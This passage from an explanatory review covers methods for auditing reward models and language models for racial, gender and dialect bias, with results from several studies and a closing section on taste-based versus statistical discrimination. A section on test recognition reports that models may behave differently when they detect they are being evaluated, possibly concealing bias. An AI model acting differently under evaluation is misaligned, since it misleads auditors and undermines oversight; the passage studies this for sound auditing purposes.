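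The reworded questions are placebo pairs, which differ in an irrelevant detail and show how large a gap the test produces when no group differs. Yang and colleagues applied the same comparison to an earlier study of medical advice that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of the 5 involved gender. Repeating the unchanged prompt was a weaker control. Of 24 effects compared with this baseline, 14 exceeded it, but 12 of those disappeared when compared with rewording.

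A placebo edit should be about as large as the edit under test. In one task, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent as Yang and colleagues reworded more of the text, from 5 to 60 percent. Rewording can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the placebo too strong and can hide a real effect.

These figures count changed answers in either direction. Arbitrary reactions to wording affect a mean score gap less, because they tend to cancel out over many pairs, though they may not if the audit uses only a few names. To check, an auditor can randomly divide the white names into two sets, measure the gap between them as if they were different groups, and repeat this many times. If 95 percent of these placebo gaps fall between −0.03 and 0.03, a gap of 0.02 between white and Black names is not unusual.

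Placebos can also expose problems in the analysis. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, ran 90 checks on a system that ranks résumés. The checks produced several borderline warnings, including one for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic cue.

### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

A planted disparity is the opposite kind of control, in which the auditor adds a gap of known size and checks that the audit finds it. Adding 0.05 to the score of every version with a white name is easy, but it tests only the statistical analysis, not whether the model detected the names. To test the whole process, a developer could add a known bias to the training labels, as Isley and colleagues did with the admissions scores, then train a new model and audit it. Yang and colleagues used a check that takes less work. After changing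 the patient's gender, they asked the model whether the patient was male, and a small model changed its answer 87 percent of the time.

Even an audit that passes these checks can't prove that a gap is exactly zero. It can show that the gap is smaller than some limit, called an equivalence bound. The auditor chooses the limit before collecting data and concludes that the gap lies within it only if the entire 90 percent confidence interval does. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and two audits both measure a gap of 0.01:

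| Standard error | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Any gap is smaller than 0.05 |
| 0.040 | −0.06 to 0.08 | The audit can't tell |

Neither gap is significant, so a report that gave only statistical significance would make the two audits look the same. Young and Matthews used equivalence bounds to show that every difference they measured in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

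### A large audit that found no bias

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit used all of these controls. They wanted to test a result from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which had 14 language models evaluate requests for financial aid. The models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some groups when they ranked requests side by side. If language models generally do this, it could explain why earlier audits disagreed about which groups they favor.

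Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). They took 12 profiles in each area from *AgentFairBench* and combined each profile with 40 names, five for each of two genders in each of four racial or ethnic groups. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The models gave ratings on a five-point scale, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates, with ties allowed.

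None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The main test, fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The interval includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so this test alone provides little evidence for or against a reversal.

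The planted disparities indicate how small an effect the ranking test could detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of four sizes to the triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates track the sizes of the planted effects, but the audit could not distinguish the two smallest planted effects from zero, and the disputed effects are about as small.

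The equivalence bounds are stronger evidence. After an inconclusive first result, Vohra and Ravikiran had each of the five models rank 600 more lists of hiring candidates. They disclosed this addition and analyzed it separately from the planned comparisons. With the extra lists included, the data ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. The largest penalty Lukk had found in rankings was 0.067 places, for Asian applicants.

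The tests could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 places in lending or triage. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage. The tests also allowed ties, so the result may not apply when a model has to rank every candidate without ties.

A small advantage for Black names remains quite plausible, though the data rule out one as large as the 0.09 points that Lukk found. Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. The intervals for both differences excluded zero before the correction for multiple comparisons.

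The audit also provides little evidence about other cues, such as dialect, or about cases unlike its 12 profiles per area. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well the models recognized the group each name was meant to signal, so weak recognition could explain some of the null results. Leaving out any one pair of first and last names changed no main estimate by more than 0.02 standard deviations, so the results depended very little on individual names.

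### Effects created by the audit itself

The order of the list affected the rankings about as much as race or gender did. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places (0.094 standard deviations) higher. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Vohra and Ravikiran placed each race in each position equally often, so order could not bias their comparison. If they had always listed the white candidate first, they would have measured an advantage for white names larger than any ranking penalty Lukk reported.

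The researchers made a similar mistake in a side experiment on the wording of the instructions. With one new wording, hiring applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43, which looked like a serious bias. But the program that assigned names to profiles had given the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, the same two sets of applications differed by 0.43 points. When the researchers distributed the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17.

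### When the model recognizes the test

People sometimes notice that they are in a study. *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* describes an experiment in which sending more than one letter from an uncommon minority group alerted the recipients and made discrimination look smaller than it was. Language models may react to tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, notes that a model might behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

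Lukk found a pattern consistent with this. When models divided $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, the racial gap averaged $36. When the requests also differed in content, which made the test less obvious, the gap averaged $121. The models may have concealed a bias when they noticed the test, but a simpler explanation is that the first gap was smaller because people who submit identical requests should get equal amounts.

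Vohra and Ravikiran designed their rankings to separate these explanations. Some lists contained four identical applications with names from different races. In others, all four names came from one group, and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. In the disguised lists, the applications also differed in quality. The researchers later showed each model its earlier request and asked about the request's purpose, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one.

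| What differed within the list | Lists tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighborhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied otherwise identical applications every time, even when only a hobby differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. However, the models called the hobby lists fairness tests as often as they did the race lists. Since the lists with identical content were always obvious tests too, the experiment can't show whether the content or the obviousness caused the ties. Either way, these lists give no estimate of bias in rankings, so all the ranking results come from the disguised lists.

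The last two columns show that the way researchers ask about recognition also affects the answers. On the multiple-choice question, models labeled 74 percent of the placebo lists as fairness tests, even though those lists compared no groups. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option seems to have suggested the answer.

Features typical of a test can change results even if the model is unaware that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six language models to complete sentences about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. Prompts that mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions led the models to favor "they" more often and "he" less often. Small changes like these to prompts from earlier studies often shifted the measured bias and sometimes reversed it.

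### Bias that appears only with realistic context

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview applicants with information technology résumés. They changed the names to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. In this simple test, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With the same instruction, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants.

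With Meta's description, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, then came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 percent of candidates. Every gap favored Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

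The models' explanations did not help find the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic cue changed. Its reasoning contained no mention of race or gender for any of them.

These results don't show why context matters. The models may have recognized the simple prompts as tests, or the company description may have interfered with the instruction not to discriminate. Some of the change could come from the yes-or-no format, since telling a model to be more selective raises the threshold for a yes. Numerical ratings of the same résumés would help separate these explanations. The models are now old, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use, but the method is still useful for checking a model that passes a simple audit.

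### What applies to a reward model

Most of the statistical problems are the same for a reward model. Scoring takes little compute, so an auditor can easily produce a million pairs, but if they are all built from 12 profiles, they still cover only those 12. Placebo pairs and corrections for multiple comparisons are just as necessary.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeated runs add little noise. List order can't matter if the model scores each text separately, but it can if the model sees two responses at once and picks one. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that language models' choices between pairs of résumés depended on which résumé came first. They also found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did.

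Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage in measuring bias with log-odds rather than final answers. When they changed a biography from a man's to a woman's, a model's log-odds of calling the person a professor rather than a nurse fell by about 0.5. But the change altered the model's final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, so a test based on final answers would have detected almost no bias.

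A model that only returns scores also cannot respond to an apparent test by declaring a tie. In the experiment by Demir and colleagues, the reward model gave identical responses different scores when only the user's race or gender changed, so simple pairs can reveal differences that a ranking of identical applications would hide. But a reward model's scores can depend on context. If raters judged answers more carefully when a prompt was obviously about discrimination, the model may have learned the same pattern. Auditors should therefore test the model with prompts like those the developer uses in training, as well as short templates.

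### Questions to ask about an audit

- What is the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect, and would a smaller one matter?
- How many different names and profiles did it use, and do the standard errors allow for their reuse?
- Did every group appear on the same profiles and, in lists, equally often in each position?
- How large a gap did placebo pairs produce, with edits of about the same size?
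- Did the audit recover a planted disparity as small as the effect in dispute?
- How many comparisons did the auditors run, which did they choose in advance, and did they correct for all of them?
- If they report no bias, how large a gap do their results rule out?
- Do the prompts and the form of the output match the way people use the model?

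## What audits of reward models have found

Audits of reward models often find gaps between groups, but the favored group varies from audit to audit. One set of reward models preferred answers from people who said they were Black. Others scored African American dialect below standard English, or ranked white faces above all others. These results conflict less than they seem to because the audits tested models trained on different data, signaled group membership in different ways and recorded different kinds of output.

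### Answers that begin "I am a woman"

Kumar and colleagues trained their own reward models, so they knew which human judgments each one had learned from. Most of the judgments came from Reddit, where users post questions and vote on each other's replies. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs replies to the same post and uses the votes to label one as better. In the main case study, they trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, on data from a legal advice forum. The resulting reward model agreed with the votes in 79 percent of comparisons.

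The auditors then put a different statement in front of each of two copies of the same reply. The reward model compared the copies in both orders, so position could not decide the winner.

| First copy | Second copy | First copy won |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | No statement | 98.8% |
| "I am a man" | No statement | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | 90.5% |
| "I am black" | No statement | 99.4% |
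| "I am white" | No statement | 90.6% |
| "I am black" | "I am white" | 79.4% |

The 98.8 percent in the first row overstates the effect of gender, because the model preferred almost any statement to none. In the third row, which is a better test, the model still preferred the woman's version nine times in ten.

The preference was strong enough to override differences in quality. When the worse of two replies began "I am a woman" and the better one had no such statement, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, to 61 percent. It fell by 9 points when the better reply began "I am a man," and rose by 6 when the researchers swapped the two statements. Putting the same statement on both replies changed accuracy by less than half a point. In a model trained on a forum about human resources, accuracy fell to 47 percent, below chance, when the better reply began "I am a man" and the worse one began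 "I am a woman."

The audit doesn't show why a model would learn this from Reddit votes. Voters may have preferred women's advice. They may also have liked replies that drew on personal experience, and people who describe their experience may mention who they are. In that case, the model could favor women even if no voter did.

### Training data and base models

To find the source of the bias, Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven base models, the pretrained language models from which reward models start. Before training each model on votes, they asked it which of the two copies was better and compared the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2." The base models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic," while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the same votes, the models had similar preferences, favoring women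 over men and Black writers over the other racial groups. The researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from the training data.

Results from another dataset support this conclusion. The researchers also trained reward models on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which a language model had written the responses. These reward models preferred responses with no statement about gender to responses with one, probably because such statements look out of place in machine-written text. The racial preference reversed, with "I am white" now usually beating "I am black," although the results for race were noisy. The gender preference did not reverse, as "I am a woman" did at least as well as "I am a man."

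Base models may still matter for other preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers started with different base models and trained them into reward models on the same data. Differences in values between the Llama and Gemma base models remained after training. The researchers measured values by scoring every word in the model's vocabulary as an answer to a question, which is not a paired test of discrimination. The two results are compatible if training data override a base model's biases only where the data contain a strong pattern. Before attributing a gap to the raters, an auditor should therefore check that it appears with more than one base model.

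The audit by Kumar and colleagues used one blunt sentence per group, and few real answers begin with such a sentence. The base models all date from 2023 or earlier. Each reward model learned from a single source of judgments, so a model trained on a broad mixture of sources might react less strongly.

### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) audited 17 publicly available reward models for bias against African American Language, also called African American Vernacular English. The audit used 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A program translated all three into the dialect using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

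All 17 models chose the response people preferred less often after the text was translated into dialect. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model preferred the refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave a PIN when it was in dialect. The test assumes that the response people preferred in mainstream English is also the better one in dialect, which the researchers checked on only a few examples. They suggest that the models did worse partly because their training data contained little of the dialect. Another possible cause is that raters disliked the dialect, and the accuracy figures can't be used to distinguish between the two.

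A second test compared the scores of the same text in dialect and in mainstream English:

| Texts | Favored mainstream English | Favored dialect | No clear preference | Range of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, translated by program | 17 models | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| 2,365 pairs written by people | 6 models | 9 models | 2 models | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favor mainstream English. The bias looks large and universal on the translated texts, but slightly more models favored the dialect on the human-written texts. Mire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to subject matter, since most of the human-written texts were tweets, which had no prompt and don't resemble chatbot responses.

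The direction of rewriting may also have contributed. In the RewardBench pairs, the dialect version was always the translation, while in most of the human-written pairs it was the original tweet, which someone had rewritten in mainstream English. If rewriting makes a text awkward and lowers its score, the RewardBench pairs exaggerate the penalty for dialect and the human-written pairs understate it. Speakers of the dialect had earlier rated texts from the spelling program at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Translating the texts back again, as Reber and colleagues recommend, would help separate the effect of dialect from that of awkward rewriting.

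The third test held the prompt fixed, so the two scores were on the same scale. Even when the prompt was in dialect, all 17 models scored the response in mainstream English higher than the one in dialect, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because users of any dialect want the better answer.

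Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in dialect. Eight models showed a gap, but the gaps were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any type of problem. Answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored slightly higher when it was in dialect. Because the dialect was in the prompt, arbitrary differences in the scale of scores between prompts could account for some of these gaps and reversals.

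In another test, Yang scored single words as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil," scored higher than words found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless." The two groups of words differ in meaning, so the result is poor evidence of a preference for the dialect. It does suggest that a penalty for dialect in a full text need not come from its individual words.

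### Faces

Developers of image generators use reward models to choose among generated pictures, filter training data and improve the generator. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited several of these reward models with sets of images that showed nearly the same person or scene but varied race and gender. Some images also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or background.

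HPS and ImageReward, two reward models trained on people's choices between images, ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest for both positive prompts and negative ones such as "a photo of a dishonest person". A white face therefore seems to have raised the score whatever the description. VQAScore, which estimates how well an image fits a text, ranked images of white people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones, so an audit using only positive descriptions would not have distinguished its bias from that of the other two models.

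When prompts named a job, male faces scored higher for jobs that men mostly hold in the United States, and female faces scored higher for some jobs that women mostly hold. But male faces also scored higher for many jobs held mostly by women, and the reverse did not happen. Knowledge of who holds each job could therefore explain at most part of the gap. The gaps were smaller when the image also showed a uniform or a workplace.

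Abdel Magid and colleagues then measured what happens when generated images are optimized for a higher reward. An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different picture. They searched for noise that produced, for example, a Black woman from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital." Keeping the prompt the same, they adjusted the noise over 100 steps to increase the reward.

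| Reward model | Pictures of nonwhite people that became pictures of white people |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures of white people nearly always continued to show white people. With ImageReward, more than 39 percent of the pictures of women also became pictures of men. In a separate test with prompts that specified gender, optimizing for the score from PickScore, another model trained on human choices, raised the share of sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

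One objection is that noise found by a special search may be fragile, so that almost any adjustment would return the generator to its usual output. To check this, the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the reward. Nonwhite people then mostly remained nonwhite, which suggests that the reward caused much of the change. An objection to how they classified race is harder to dismiss. They used CLIP to find which group's average photograph each picture most resembled, so a change in lighting or style might count as a change of race.

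Some of these biases came from a source other than the people who chose between images. CLIP was trained to match images with text, not to predict preferences, yet it generally ranked Black people last, and PickScore and HPS both start from a version of CLIP. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) compared five models trained on human preferences with two controls that were not, CLIP and one other model. The results suggest that the five learned raters' liking for attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected, perhaps because its raters' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. Audits of race and gender bias need to consider attractiveness too, since faces matched on other features may still differ in it.

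Results can also change between versions of one reward model, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. In *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), adding version 2.0 of HPS to CLIP raised the average on a measure of gender bias from −0.07 to 0.60. Version 2.1 produced no detectable change, and neither did PickScore.

### Agreement with different groups of users

All of these audits measure how a model scores texts or images associated with a group. A developer might also want to know whose preferences the model predicts best. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined this using PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world rated responses to their own questions and gave details about themselves. For each of nine reward models, the researchers calculated how often the model and the users in each group preferred the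 same response, then took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Attribute | Difference in agreement, lowest to highest of nine models | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points | 8 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points | 9 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 |

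The four attributes not shown are education, employment, marital status and English proficiency. Religion has the largest differences, but differences tend to grow with the number of groups, and small groups add noise. PRISM has ten religious categories and three genders. If a group has 100 comparisons and a true agreement rate of 60 percent, its measured rate has a standard error of about 5 points. A difference of 10.1 points between religions was not significant for one model, while a difference of 4.2 points between ethnic groups was significant for another.

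Agreement can differ between groups even if the reward model has no bias. People asked their own questions, so one group may have rated responses that were harder to rank. A group whose members disagree with each other will agree less with any single model. Equal agreement doesn't rule out bias either. A reward model could predict men's and women's choices equally well and still subtract points from every answer signed by a woman, if both men and women rated those answers lower.

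Li and colleagues separately tested how reward models treat each group's views. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of a given group, then scored the answers with reward models, where higher scores are better. Answers written as a white person averaged −5.47, compared with −5.79 for a Black person and −6.33 for an Indigenous person. Answers written as a woman scored −5.47, slightly above those written as a man (−5.57), and answers written as a nonbinary person scored −6.02. Answers written as a nonreligious person scored above those written as a member of any religion tested.

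These answers are not matched pairs, because two answers could differ in opinion, length and tone as well as in the group they were meant to represent. A language model may also rely on stereotypes when it imitates a group. The test therefore measures how a reward model scores text that another model wrote in imitation of Buddhists or Indigenous people, which may differ greatly from what those people would write.

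### Hiring decisions by finished language models

A reward model affects the public mainly through the language model that it helps to train. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 finished language models with a design based on the large hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A second comparison varied gender. These are some of the results:

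| Model | Released | "Yes" answers, race test | White minus Black, in points (95 percent interval) | Male minus female, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
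| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favored white names or men. Of the 13 models released from 2024 on, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. After a correction for multiple tests, seven of the nine still favored Black names. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favored women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023 overcorrected for the earlier bias and that newer methods may be moving models back toward neutral.

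The evidence for a change after 2023 is weak because it depends on a single older model. Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5 when it rated applicants for teaching jobs. The two audits differed in the jobs, the length of the applications and the form of the answer, and may have used different versions of the model, any of which could explain the reversal. The later models are better evidence, since they came from eight developers and none significantly favored white names.

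The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare than their directions. GPT-3.5's gap is almost the same as the 2.1-point gap Kline and colleagues measured among employers, but those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5's answer was yes for 91 percent. Its rejection rate was about 10 percent for candidates with Black names and 8 percent for those with white names. Across the 14 models, the share of yes answers in the race test ranged from 13 to 91 percent, which alone could make their gaps differ in size.

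The audit also can't show how much any reward model contributed. The later language models differ from GPT-3.5 in size and original training text, as well as in how developers trained them on preferences. Finding the cause would require comparing the same model before and after each stage of training.

### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in several ways at once:

| Audit | Cue | Output | Favored |
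|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Reddit votes | Statement by the writer of the answer | Choice between two copies | Women, Black writers |
| Kumar and colleagues, Anthropic data | Statement by the writer of the answer | Choice between two copies | White over Black writers |
| Mire and colleagues, translated texts | Dialect | Score | Mainstream English |
| Mire and colleagues, human-written texts | Dialect | Score | Varies by model |
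| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Face | Score | White people, in HPS and ImageReward |
| Gao and colleagues | Name of a job candidate | Yes or no | White names in GPT-3.5, Black names or neither later |

Data are the clearest explanation, because the racial preference reversed when Kumar and colleagues changed the dataset but kept the statements, the base models and the form of the output the same. No such experiment exists for the other rows, so a difference between, say, image reward models and hiring models could have many causes.

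Some findings appear to conflict because their cues describe different people. In the Reddit experiment, "I am a woman" described the person giving advice. Demir and colleagues varied the description of the person asking, and found that identical answers scored higher when that person was white or male. A reward model could favor women as advisers and men as users, so the two results don't contradict each other. The second result is also less certain because it compares scores across prompts, and the scale of each prompt's scores is arbitrary.

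Names and dialects also test different things. A language model can favor candidates with Black names while a reward model scores African American dialect lower, because most of the text in a hiring audit is in standard English whatever the candidate's name. The contrasting results from the two sets of texts used by Mire and colleagues also reflect a difference in the cue. The reward models were the same, but the texts, their subjects and the direction of rewriting differed.

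The output format can hide a bias or create one. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reviews four audits of AI decision models that reached different conclusions. One reported that swapping pronouns changed between 1 and 18 percent of decisions about occupations. Another found no demographic effect in one of the same models, partly because the model tended to choose the first option or answer "don't know." A third removed the option to abstain, and the model confidently chose stereotyped answers instead. In the fourth, prompts designed to induce bias changed the probabilities the model reported but not the answers it selected. But a change of format doesn't always matter, as Vohra and Ravikiran found when they compared ratings with rankings.

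When a new audit contradicts an older one, the quickest way to find out why is to run both sets of cases on the same model with the same output format. If the results still differ, the difference comes from the cases, and the auditor can change the cue, the subject and the text length one at a time. If the results agree, the next step is to restore the original output formats. If the results differ only on the original models, their training is the likely cause, and retraining one base model on each dataset would test whether the human judgments produced the difference.

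## Separating taste from belief in human decisions

When a reward model learns a gap between groups from human judgments, the people who made those judgments may have disliked one group, held an accurate belief about it, or held a mistaken one. A paired test alone can't distinguish these causes. Economists who study employers and landlords have found that they can often do so by changing what the decision maker knows. This is easier than separating people's preferences from their errors in general, because researchers control what each applicant's file contains and can ask decision makers what they believe about a group.

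### Three sources of the same gap

The standard model of taste-based bias comes from a 1957 book by the economist Gary Becker. In his model, some employers dislike employing Black workers, so they hire them only for lower pay, even though the workers are equally productive. The main objection, which Kenneth Arrow raised and Onuchic (2023) reviews in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, is that employers without this dislike would make larger profits and should eventually take over a competitive market. Later models avoid this conclusion by assuming that looking for work takes time. If some employers refuse to hire Black workers, those workers have worse prospects elsewhere and will accept lower pay, so even an unprejudiced employer can gain by offering them less.

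Accurate beliefs can produce a gap between groups without any dislike. In a 1972 model by Edmund Phelps, an employer sees only an imperfect sign of a worker's productivity, such as a test score. If one group is less productive on average, the employer's best guess of productivity is lower for its workers than for workers from the other group with the same scores. In 1977, Aigner and Cain considered two groups that are equally productive, but the test is less accurate for one of them. The employer then gives less weight to that group's scores, which hurts its strong workers and helps its weak ones. In the simplest version, average pay is the same for both groups, but it differs if employers dislike risk.

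Employers can also make their own beliefs come true. In models that follow Arrow's 1973 work, workers decide whether to pay for training that employers can't observe directly. If employers expect few members of a group to train, they discount that group's good test results. Members of the group then gain less from training, so few of them train.

In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2025) study discrimination based on incorrect beliefs about groups, which economists have usually assumed to be correct. A belief may be wrong because of a stereotype, missing information or bad reasoning. Suppose a pool has 80 white candidates, of whom 8 are top performers, and 20 nonwhite candidates, of whom 4 are. Top performers are twice as common among the nonwhite candidates, but someone who looks only at a list of top performers will see twice as many white people.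 *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* attributes some discrimination to ignoring group sizes in this way. Participants in its experiments favored information about top performers when they could choose, even though it made their beliefs less accurate.

### A formula for the evaluator's score

One formula covers all three sources:

score = reliability × signal + (1 − reliability) × believed group average − taste penalty.

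- The signal is what the file shows about the person's quality, such as a test result or a review.
- Reliability is the share of the variation in signals that reflects real differences in quality rather than luck. It runs from 0, for a worthless signal, to 1, for a perfect one.
- The believed group average is the average quality that the evaluator expects from the person's group, rightly or wrongly.
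- The taste penalty is the number of points the evaluator subtracts for membership in a group, whatever the person's quality. It is negative if the evaluator favors the group.

The first two terms are Phelps's model, and the last adds Becker's. An evaluator who relies partly on the group average is not necessarily making a mistake, because a very good result on a short test is often partly luck. The best guess about the person therefore lies between the result and the average.

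Suppose a host who rents out a room scores two guests, one white and one Black, on a scale where the average guest is 0. Each guest has one review, with a value of 1, and a single review has a reliability of 0.5. The host has no taste penalty but believes that white guests average 0.2 and Black guests −0.2, a difference of 0.4. The scores are

white guest: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60,

Black guest: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.40.

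The gap of 0.20 is half the believed difference, because the host relies on the group average for half of each guess.

Now suppose each guest has four reviews, which also average 1. A reliability of 0.5 means that luck and real quality contribute equally to the variation in single reviews. Averaging four reviews cuts the variance due to luck to a quarter, as long as their errors are independent, so reliability rises to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The gap falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A second host believes that the groups are equally good but subtracts 0.20 from every Black guest's score, and for this host the extra reviews don't change the gap:

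| Host | Reviews | White guest | Black guest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the groups differ by 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Believes the groups differ by 0.4 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Has a taste penalty of 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Has a taste penalty of 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Many people probably have some of both. If a third host's gap falls from 0.20 to 0.14, then

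0.5 × believed difference + taste penalty = 0.20,

0.2 × believed difference + taste penalty = 0.14.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a believed difference of 0.2, which leaves a taste penalty of 0.10. The researcher also needs to know how reliable the host thinks the reviews are, and can estimate this by varying the reviews. At a reliability of 0.5, a review one point better raises the score by half a point.

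None of this depends on whether the first host is right about the groups. If Black and white guests are in fact equally good, the host's belief is false, but the gap still falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Information about individuals therefore separates taste from belief, but not true belief from false. A different kind of information can do that. The researcher can tell the host the true group averages, which should change the gap only if the host was wrong about them:

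| Cause of the gap of 0.20 | Gap with four reviews | Gap after learning the true group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Accurate belief (the groups differ by 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Mistaken belief (the groups are equal) | 0.08 | 0 |

### Why decisions and outcomes are not enough

Without such extra information, many combinations of taste and belief fit the same decisions. When each guest has one review, any row of this table produces a gap of 0.20:

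| Believed difference | Taste penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 |

The host in the last row has the lowest opinion of Black guests but partly offsets this by favoring them. Bohren and colleagues call a set of combinations of belief and taste like this an isodiscrimination curve. The full set is larger, because a host could also hold different beliefs about how much each group varies or how reliable its reviews are.

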